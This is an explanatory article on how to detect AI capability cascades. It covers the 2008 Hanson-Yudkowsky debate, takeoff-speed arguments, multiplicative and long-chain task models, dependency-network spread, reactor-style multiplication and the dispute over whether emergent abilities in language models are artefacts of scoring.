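# Detecting capability cascades in AI: how to tell when one small gain makes many others reachable

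## What a capability cascade is

A capability cascade is a sequence in which gaining one capability puts different capabilities within an AI system's reach, and each of those may do the same. The idea comes from arguments about how fast AI might advance. When abilities arrive independently, testing each one gives a fair picture of what a system can do and what its successor will probably do, but when some abilities make others reachable, a new system can perform much like the last one on most tests and still be close to a large change. Knowing which case applies is useful to forecasters, regulators and the people who test AI systems before release.

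### The systems and how people measure them

Most of the evidence on capability cascades concerns language models, which are programs that predict how a piece of text continues. By predicting repeatedly, a language model can write answers, computer code or plans. Developers train a model by running a very large amount of text through a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and changing the numbers little by little so that the predictions improve. The average error of those predictions, called the training loss, falls as training goes on, but no one can tell from a lower loss which tasks the model can now do.

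Training an AI model takes compute, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses to mean the processing power, hardware and computational capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. Developers also improve a model after its initial training by refining it for particular tasks or letting it work through intermediate steps before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to these later techniques, so a new ability does not always require a bigger model.

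An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to act, look at the result and act again until it finishes a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A high score on one benchmark also doesn't imply a high score on another. Bengio and colleagues call AI performance "jagged" because leading systems in February 2026 could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

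### Capability, cascade, threshold effect, feedback loop

A footnote in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) equates a system's capabilities with the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions. A stricter definition works better for detecting change. Under this definition, a capability is something an AI system can do reliably under stated conditions, as distinct from its score on any one test. For example, a model can multiply six-digit numbers without a calculator if it gets them right nearly every time, regardless of the numbers chosen or the wording of the request. A score of 80 per cent on a published arithmetic test is not enough to establish a capability. The model may have seen the answers in training, which would raise its score, or it may have lost the other 20 per cent by writing its answers in the wrong format.

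As an example of a cascade, suppose an agent learns to read error messages and correct its own code. It can then install software that nobody set up for it, and use that software to analyse laboratory data or edit film. Correcting code is a prerequisite for installing the software, meaning that the agent could not gain or use the second capability without the first.

A threshold effect is a large change in results caused by a small change in an input near a certain level. For example, a river can rise against a levee for days without flooding the town, until one more centimetre sends water over the top.

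A feedback loop is a process whose output speeds it up, as when interest in a savings account earns more interest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the loop that most concerns AI researchers, in which AI systems help develop more advanced successors.

Cascades, feedback loops and thresholds can each occur without the others, though they can also combine and people often confuse them. Feedback makes a savings account grow without adding any new capability. A cascade may pass through three or four capabilities and stop without speeding up the first. A threshold may lie within a single capability that makes no others reachable.

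### The debate of 2008

The idea of a cascade entered the discussion of AI in late 2008, when two bloggers, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave three reasons why progress might come in jumps. The next day he added two more, recursion (a mind redesigning itself) and "magic" (his word for solutions that people of an earlier time could not have imagined).

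He used "cascade" to mean that one thing leads to another. His main example was the human brain. Chimpanzees already model the minds of other chimpanzees. He guessed that in the human line this ability led to better modelling of oneself, which supported recursive thought, which made language possible, which gave rise to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. The sequence never began in chimpanzees. He said our ancestors "fell up the stairs", because each improvement happened to lie close to the next. Natural selection kept up a steady pressure and did not have to speed up.

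His other example was farming. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought. He was more interested in what farming led to. Settled, repetitive work gave rise to regular trade, which led to records of debt, which led to writing. Farm surpluses and cities also supported specialists, who could spend a lifetime on a subject that a hundred farmers would have thought about now and then.

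The second reason is cycles, which later writers usually call feedback loops. Yudkowsky treated a cycle as a very regular kind of cascade, in which the output returns as input to the same process, and he compared it to the chain reaction in the first atomic pile. The third, insight, is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His standard example is calculus. The nearest thing he could find in evolution was the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which could make far more kinds of protein than it was making when it first evolved. An insight helps with many problems at once, whereas the steps from farming to writing follow one another in order, so an observer who expects only orderly chains would miss the broader pattern. Insights do not cycle, however, because nobody can repeat Newton's step and get a calculus that is twice as powerful.

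Yudkowsky acknowledged that the evolutionary story has little support. He ended his chain of hominid improvements with "or something" because the fossil record doesn't show what happened in which order or why. He thought predicting which things will cascade was "a very difficult sort of problem". He also conceded that the human case is a sample of one, and that the process of improvement behind it was very unlike human thought. His chain is best read as an illustration of what a cascade would look like, not as proof that this one took place.

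*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two men's posts. Hanson began his argument with a case in which the conditions for a runaway looked excellent but none occurred. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 he showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Its inventions had not made it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

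He applied the same reasoning to the examples in Yudkowsky's post. He argued that insights differ enormously in scope and probably follow something like a power law, with a great many narrow ones and very few broad ones. He accepted that writing was one of the changes that came with farming, but found it historically implausible as the main cause of the faster growth. He thought specialisation was a more likely cause, but doubted that too.

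Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved too small a part of the work. A computer mouse saves time at the keyboard but doesn't speed up thinking. Kaj Sotala illustrates the argument with figures in a summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky. If a team makes a 50 per cent improvement to something that accounts for 5 per cent of its performance, it gains 2.5 per cent overall, which may be too little to help it find the next improvement. If the same thing accounts for half of its performance, the gain is 25 per cent.

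Hanson and Yudkowsky partly agreed about thresholds. In 2011 Hanson wrote that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and that humans reached this threshold but chimpanzees did not. He rejected the idea that one powerful step in AI design would matter more than the slow accumulation of knowledge. By Sotala's account, Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent.

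Language models have since partly supported both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Hanson expected the abilities of future systems to come mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources, which fits language models well, since they learn from an enormous body of text using an enormous amount of compute. But today's chatbots also depend on a single design, the transformer, introduced in 2017. A design with so many uses is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by an insight.

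### Two expectations that still divide forecasters

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case for jumps in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They point out that a human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has broadly the same parts, with no extra module for engineering. Brains in the human line grew gradually, yet humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees have not. Something similar might happen with AI once a missing piece, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training, is in place and the whole system "clicks". Another possibility is that many factors each have to be good enough before any of them helps much. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where such thresholds lie or how near current systems are to one.

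Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will normally build it first. He adds that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect, so change would be both continuous and very fast. He defines a "slow" takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years; doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

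Christiano regards the comparison with chimpanzees as the best argument against him. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their usefulness in science or industry, so the leap in those abilities from chimpanzees to humans was close to a side effect of selection for something else. AI developers, however, aim at usefulness directly, so he thinks they will find and sell the intermediate versions. He allows that nuclear weapons are a large exception to the historical pattern. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

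The history of technology tends to support Christiano's gradualist view. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines whether human-level AI would bring a sudden jump, and concludes that large breaks in an existing trend are rare. It sets aside cases in which something goes from nothing to its first working example, since every measure that begins at zero must do this once. The first appearance of an AI ability is likewise an ordinary event and shows very little by itself. The gradualist argument also assumes that a slightly worse version is nearly as useful, which isn't always true. For example, a bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river can't carry traffic.

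If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an observer would see the component abilities improve for a long time while systems kept failing at tasks that need all of them together. Then one system would begin to succeed at many different tasks within a short period, and its developer would pull ahead of competitors. Economic statistics would give little warning, because the earlier versions had earned little. On Christiano's view, weak, expensive and unreliable versions of each ability would come first, probably from several developers at about the same time. People would use them, and the economic effects would be clear before the strong versions arrived. Sarma and colleagues describe another position, in which shortages of hardware, data or theoretical ideas hold back progress however much AI contributes to research. A promising run of new abilities would then slow down because of a shortage that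 AI could not fix.

Telling these apart is hard, partly because observers have access to different information. Sarma and colleagues note that rapid gains could take place inside AI laboratories before the public sees any product. Outsiders would then see a sudden jump between two releases, while staff would have seen continuous improvement. How sudden a gain looks also depends on what is plotted. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol shocked the world, although researchers could afterwards draw a graph of methods that had been improving all along.

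A cascade could occur whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. If abilities first arrive in weak form, a weak version of one can make weak versions of others reachable, at a pace people can follow. Proof of a cascade would therefore not settle the argument over speed, and a smooth average curve does not rule a cascade out.

### What has to be shown

Suppose someone announces that a new agent has learned to correct its own code, and that this has started a cascade of a dozen other abilities. Four things must be true before we should believe the claim.

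A capability cascade requires a real jump in ability. The agent must have become better at correcting code, and a higher score does not guarantee that, since leaked test questions or a change in the scoring rule can raise the score even if the agent has not improved. Researchers still dispute how many of the "emergent" abilities of larger models involved a sudden gain in ability rather than just a sudden rise in score.

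In a capability cascade, the later abilities must depend on the first. If an agent installs software by using its skill at correcting code, removing that skill should stop it from installing software. If it can still install software, the two abilities merely appeared together.

The gains also have to spread to other abilities. Higher scores on ten programming benchmarks may be a gain in one capability, measured ten times. Farming meets this condition because writing and specialised professions, which followed it, are plainly different from growing grain.

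Finally, the initial gain has to cause the others. Hanson pressed Yudkowsky hardest on this point. He agreed that growth had accelerated with farming and that writing was among the changes, but he denied that writing explained the acceleration. With AI, the obvious rival explanation is that developers raised many abilities at once by using more compute or better data. To rule this out, an investigator has to show that the other abilities would have improved less with the same compute and data if the agent had not learned to correct its code.

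## How a small gain can have a large effect

A small improvement in an AI system can have a large effect on what it achieves, for at least four reasons. A task may need many parts to work at once. A long job may fail if any step goes wrong. One new capability may be the missing prerequisite for several others. Each gain may also lead to further gains. Seeing a small change followed by a large one isn't enough to identify the cause, but each cause produces a different pattern in test results.

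### Tasks that need every part

Suppose a task has m parts, the system gets each part right with probability q, and one failed part makes the whole task fail. The chance of success is then qᵐ. With ten parts, a system that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time completes the task 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per part it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so a gain of five points on each part raises the success rate for the whole task by 25 points.

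Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used this formula to explain why small differences in workers' skill can produce very large differences in output and wages. The title refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. The second assumption often does not hold for AI systems. If a model can recognise a failed part and try it once more, q rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and success on the ten-part task rises from 11 to 66 per cent.

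Parts are rarely equally good. If nine parts each succeed with probability 0.95 and one with probability 0.10, the system succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. Raising only the weak part to 0.90 increases this to 57 per cent, whereas making the other nine perfect would increase it only to 10 per cent. The effect of the weak part can't be seen from the average, which is 0.865 before the improvement, because a system with all ten parts at 0.865 would succeed 23 per cent of the time.

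Many tasks may depend on the same weak skill. If a model reads scanned tables badly, and twenty otherwise unrelated tasks require reading them, then improving that skill raises its success rate on all twenty by the same factor.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea that task qualities multiply to jobs that machines partly take over. They find that firms may suddenly automate several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes what a firm gains by automating the rest. They conclude that forecasters should look at the bottlenecks in a job, since the average exposure of its tasks to automation can be misleading.

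The formula does not hold when the parts fail together. If the only cause of failure is a misread instruction that ruins all ten parts, a system with q at 0.90 succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 35 per cent, and a small gain in q has only a small effect.

Where qᵐ applies, scores on the parts rise steadily while success on the whole task stays low and then climbs steeply. An engineer can test whether a part is weak by supplying its correct output by hand and checking whether success on the whole task improves. The same formula can also produce a misleading jump, because steady improvement looks like a steep curve on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers.

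### Long chains of steps

A similar calculation gives the length of task that a system can complete half the time. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. This equals one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. An accuracy of 99 per cent per step gives about 69 steps, 99.5 per cent gives 138, and 99.9 per cent gives 693. When accuracy is high, n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

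*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula by assuming that accuracy stays the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The researchers then measured how far real models depart from it. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of the trials. Mistakes would add up even at constant accuracy, but accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

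To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attributed to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further when they inserted wrong answers, and fell more as they inserted more of them, so seeing its own mistakes made a model more likely to make new ones. The largest models coped well with the length but not with the errors. Qwen3 models that work through a problem before answering coped with both, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

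Sinha and colleagues also measured the most steps a model could carry out in a single reply while still getting the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. With 0.8 in place of 0.5 in the formula, the first two results correspond to accuracies of about 99.99 and 99.95 per cent per step. A test of single steps would hardly detect that difference, yet GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison is limited because a model could in theory add the numbers in parallel, which would make the chain shorter than the step count. The researchers also regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

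A model can complete longer tasks if it corrects its own errors, but only shorter ones if each error leads to more. Suppose a model errs on one step in 100 but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors without making new ones. Only one step in 1,000 then stays wrong, the same as if the model had made a tenth as many errors and fixed none. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from about 69 steps to about 693.

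Real tasks do not divide into equal steps, but their length can be measured by how long they take a person. The research organisation METR ran AI agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and reasoning and compared their success rates with the time people needed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks.

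Under Ord's model, an agent should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 80 per cent success at 15 minutes and 50 per cent at 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to a third, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

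Hamilton (2026) refitted the METR data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and it fitted about as well as the curve METR uses. In his fits, the failure rate fell as tasks went on for every model, and most strongly for people. He took this as a sign that people are better at correcting errors. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the rate was probably not constant. He added that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99 per cent reliability, because the length estimated from Hamilton's curve is one-twentieth of METR's estimate.

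*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that such curves cannot establish a falling failure rate, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. For example, suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10 per cent. Among very short tasks, an extra minute turns 5.5 per cent of the agent's successes into failures. Among 30-minute tasks, almost all of its successes are on the easier half, so an extra minute turns only about 1.5 per cent of them into failures. The failure rate therefore appears to fall with task length, although it is constant within every task.

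Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations, and METR had published many such runs. Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. In the older of two data releases, the rate seemed to rise for five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. These findings rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. A rising rate might also have a cause other than accumulating errors, since tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. The chain formula is therefore a reasonable baseline for tasks that an agent completes about half the time, but it is unreliable at very high success rates.

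If a surprising gain comes from better accuracy per step, scores on short tasks will have barely changed, while the longest tasks the model can complete will have lengthened by a similar factor in unrelated subjects. Completing longer tasks is, by itself, more of the same capability. It starts a cascade only if it makes something different possible, such as carrying an experiment through from design to analysis.

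### Spread through a dependency map

A dependency map shows which capabilities need which others. A capability v becomes reachable when the system has every prerequisite of v. The condition is P(v) ⊆ S, where P(v) is the set of v's prerequisites and S is the set of capabilities the system has. When the system gains a capability, S grows to include it, and the condition must be checked again.

Take a system that has A and B and then gains C.

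| Capability | Prerequisites | After the system gains C |
|---|---|---|
| D | A and C | Opens in the first round |
| E | B and C | Opens in the first round |
| F | D and E | Opens in the second round |
| G | F | Opens in the third round |
| H | C and X | Stays closed, because the system lacks X |

Gaining C has made four other capabilities reachable, though only D and E depend on it directly. If the system had lacked A, gaining C would have made only E reachable. If the system later gains X, H will become reachable at once, and anyone who began watching at that point would credit X alone, even though H also requires C.

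The example assumes that each prerequisite is indispensable, but the system might be able to reach F by a route that doesn't require C. It also assumes that the system gains each capability as soon as it can. In practice, a developer may have to train the system for it or provide suitable tools, so a reachable capability can remain unused for a long time. Drawing a correct map for a real system is also difficult.

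Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, wanted to explain why a large system can absorb many shocks and then collapse after one that was no larger. He had fads, new technologies and power failures in mind. In his model, every point in a random network is either off or on, and it switches on when the fraction of its neighbours that are on reaches its threshold. If the threshold is 0.18, a point with five neighbours switches on when one of them is on (a fraction of 0.20), but a point with six does not (0.17). Watts calls a point vulnerable if one neighbour can switch it on.

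A small start can spread widely only if enough vulnerable points are linked to one another. Watts's condition is that the sum of d(d − 1)v(d)p(d) over all values of d must exceed z. Here p(d) is the share of points with d neighbours, v(d) is the share of those points that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing the sum by z gives the average number of onward links from each new point the cascade reaches, counting links only from vulnerable points. If this average is above 1, the cascade can keep going.

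In the simplest version of the network, with every threshold at 0.18, the average is about 0.8 when points have a mean of 0.8 neighbours, 1.7 when they have four, and 0.3 when they have eight. Wide cascades therefore occur only between two limits. A cascade has too few paths to follow if the network is too sparse, and if it is too dense, most points have so many neighbours that one active neighbour makes little difference.

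Watts checked this with simulations in which he switched on a single point. Near the sparse limit, cascades came in all sizes, and points with many neighbours were much more likely than average to start a large one. Near the dense limit, almost every cascade died out immediately, but in one of 1,000 trials the cascade spread to the whole network. Nothing about the starting point in that trial distinguished it from the starting points in the others. Once a cascade is large, it can also switch on points that need more than one active neighbour, because several of their neighbours are now active.

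Capabilities differ from the points in this model because prerequisites work in one direction and a capability usually needs all of its prerequisites. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* describes a version with one-way links, in which a point responds only to its incoming links, as a capability depends only on its prerequisites. A capability that lacks exactly one prerequisite is the closest equivalent of a vulnerable point. Three capabilities were in this position before the system gained C. D and E lacked only C, and G lacked only F, while F and H each lacked two prerequisites. To judge how far a gain could spread, an evaluator should look for capabilities that are one prerequisite short and check whether they lead to others, rather than only count the arrows that leave the new capability.

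The size of a cascade also depends on how many points are active at the start. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that with enough of them, large cascades occur whatever the threshold. A new model may improve in dozens of ways at once, so if many new abilities appear after its release, they may not have begun with one small gain.

When a gain spreads through a map, the new capabilities differ from one another and appear in the order of their prerequisites. D and E come before F, which comes before G. H does not improve, even though it uses C, and this helps distinguish such a spread from a general improvement in the model.

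### When gains multiply

The size of a cascade can be estimated without tracing which capability opens which. It depends on the multiplication number, k, which is the average number of further gains that each gain directly brings about. One gain brings k more on average, those bring k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total including the first gain is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k). The total is 2 gains at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A rise in k from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore adds only half a gain to the total, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. If k is above 1, each round of gains is larger than the last on average, and the process can continue until something stops it.

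Multipliers below the critical level are common in economics. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes one that arises when firms supply one another, because higher output at one firm gives others more to work with. Goods that firms buy from each other account for about half of revenue. If half of each gain passes on in this way, k is 0.5 and the total effect is twice the original gain.

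The best-known case of k passing 1 is the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. *The First Reactor* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1982) explains that impurities absorb some neutrons and others escape, so nobody knew at first whether k could exceed 1. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account known as the Smyth Report, gives the finished reactor's k as about 1.0006 with all neutron absorbers removed.

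Yudkowsky used Fermi's nuclear pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* to show how much can depend on a tiny difference. At a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.9994, each neutron supplied from outside would have led to about 1,700 in total, and the reaction would have levelled off. At 1.0006, its intensity doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The pile therefore behaved very differently with 57 layers than with 56.

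A pile shows measurable signs as k approaches 1, and Fermi's team used them to predict when theirs would become critical. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) gives the example of a reactor with a source of 1,000 neutrons per second, where the neutron level is 2,500 per second at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986. Operators plot the inverse of this multiplication, which falls to zero as k reaches 1. In 1942 the team measured the activity at the centre of the pile every night, plotted a similar quantity against the number of layers, and extended the line to zero to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. Calculations based on separate tests of the materials had been less accurate. According to Smyth, the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. He also reports that just below the critical point the intensity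 took a long time to settle after each adjustment.

The method works because neutrons are much alike. Yudkowsky warned in the same post that discoveries are all different and have no common unit. Nobody can repeatedly apply the same software improvement to the same line of code. But he thought that someone looking at a self-improving AI in broad enough terms might still ask about its average multiplication number, if improvements triggered one another very regularly.

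The formula also requires k to stay constant, but k may fall as easy discoveries run out. Suppose k starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 with each round. The rounds grow at first, from 1 gain to 1.2 and then 1.3, but then shrink, and the process ends after about eight gains in all. Models of AI research therefore use growth equations in which each advance can make the next one harder. The value of k also doesn't determine speed. At k = 1.1, the number of gains per round doubles in a little over seven rounds, but a round could last a week or a decade.

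Estimating k from a single cascade is misleading. In the example above, the system gained C, D, E, F and G. Four of these five gains followed from earlier ones, so k appears to be 4/5, or 0.8, and 1/(1 − 0.8) equals the total of five. Calculated this way, k is below 1 for any cascade that has already stopped, and it only restates the cascade's size. A useful estimate needs many starting gains, including those that led to no others, and a consistent rule for what counts as a separate gain.

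If gains multiply, they should keep coming in successive rounds after the original push has ended. As k approaches 1, each starting gain should lead to more gains in total, and the rounds should take longer to die away. If developers keep adding compute throughout, their spending could produce the same pattern without any multiplication.

### Telling the four apart

These mechanisms can work together. A model that learns to check its own work may complete longer chains of steps, and it may also gain the prerequisite for a new capability. Timing helps to tell the mechanisms apart, since improving a component shared by many tasks improves them all at once, whereas gains that spread from one capability to the next through prerequisites take several rounds. Outsiders will miss this difference if all the rounds happen between two releases.

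| Mechanism | Formula | What an observer would see | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task that needs every part | Success = qᵐ | Scores on the parts rise steadily; success on the whole stays low and then climbs steeply. Tasks that share a weak part improve together. | Supply the weak part's correct output and see whether the whole task recovers. |
| A long chain of steps | Length completed half the time = ln 0.5 / ln p | Scores on single steps barely change, but the longest manageable tasks lengthen by a similar factor in many subjects. | Test similar tasks at several lengths; doubling the length should roughly square the success rate. |
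| Spread through a dependency map | v opens when P(v) ⊆ S | Different capabilities appear in the order of their prerequisites; those that lack another prerequisite do not improve. | Remove the first capability and see whether the later ones fail. |
| Multiplication | Total gains = 1/(1 − k), for k below 1 | Gains continue in rounds after the first push; as k nears 1, the totals grow and the rounds take longer to die away. | Hold compute and staff fixed and count the further gains from many separate starts. |

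## Checking whether a sudden jump is real

A test score can jump because of how researchers scored the test, how many questions they asked, or which training runs they looked at. The dispute over emergent abilities led to checks for each of these causes that work on any reported jump.

### Abilities that seemed to arrive at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend in the smaller models. On a graph of scores against training compute, the scores stay close to random guessing for several model sizes and then climb well above it.

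"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion. Another example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of word meanings called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had suggested.

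*137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a later list by Wei, includes 67 entries from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, and 51 from MMLU. The total depends heavily on how one counts, because the 51 MMLU entries are subjects in a single exam with one answer format and may reflect far fewer than 51 separate gains. Two researchers sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand because they thought any numerical rule for "near-random" would be just as subjective.

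Different models also did not always gain an ability at the same size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this.

The researchers had also warned that a score that requires an exact match could make many small improvements look like one jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models scored near chance, but the probability they gave to the right answer rose with model size. When the researchers rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, however, the jump remained, and they concluded that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

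### How scoring and small samples produce jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring explained much more than that. They started from the observation that a model's average error usually falls smoothly as its size, N, increases. If the error follows a power law, the chance of getting one token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c and α are constants and α is negative. This chance rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows.

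An all-or-nothing score on an answer of L tokens is then about p^L, the same formula as for a task that needs every part. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). Suppose four models of increasing size get each digit right 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. On five-digit answers they average 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 wrong digits, which is steady progress. They get the whole answer right 0.2, 3, 17 and 59 per cent of the time, which looks like little progress followed by a sudden jump. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledged that a model's errors are not independent, but found that the resulting curves still resembled the published ones.

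The researchers tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the jump appeared on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens a person would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with model size, so the difference came from the scoring alone.

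Small test sets also make gradual progress look more sudden. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so a reader may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model beat chance, even with no partial credit. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as the formula predicts.

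Schaeffer and colleagues could not obtain outputs from most of the models with claimed emergent abilities, so they used the published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if the models had really changed, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. Instead, the hand-labelled jumps appeared under only 4 of 39 metrics, and two metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of them. One was exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. The 92 per cent figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics, since most of the jumps will appear under widely used metrics whatever the cause.

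To test the idea more directly, the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers on multiple-choice tasks where its performance had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer.

Finally, they created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump in quite different kinds of network, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

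BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and Schaeffer and his co-authors counted about 40 metrics and ten families of models, which gives up to 88,000 combinations. A few of these would probably show a jump just by chance. The researchers claimed only that some reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, and did not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

### What the replies defeat and what they leave standing

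Wei replied the same year in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepting that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denying that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to show whether the model can add.

Smooth progress on partial-credit scores does not rule out an important change. Accuracy on each digit can rise steadily while reliable success on whole answers arrives over a narrow range of model sizes. This is consistent with Schaeffer's finding that the models' underlying skill at arithmetic had been growing all along.

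Wei also gave examples in which softer scoring doesn't remove the jump. On a task that asks for words in the phonetic alphabet, the curve for the probability of the right answer bends sharply upward, and several partial-credit scores rise steeply at the same model size. These cases show that harsh scoring doesn't explain every jump. They are weaker evidence that the change was instantaneous, because developers train models in only a few sizes. PaLM came in three sizes, each about eight times larger than the one before, so a rapid but continuous rise could have occurred between two of them. Wei replied that a rise after a flat line would still be hard to predict from the flat part.

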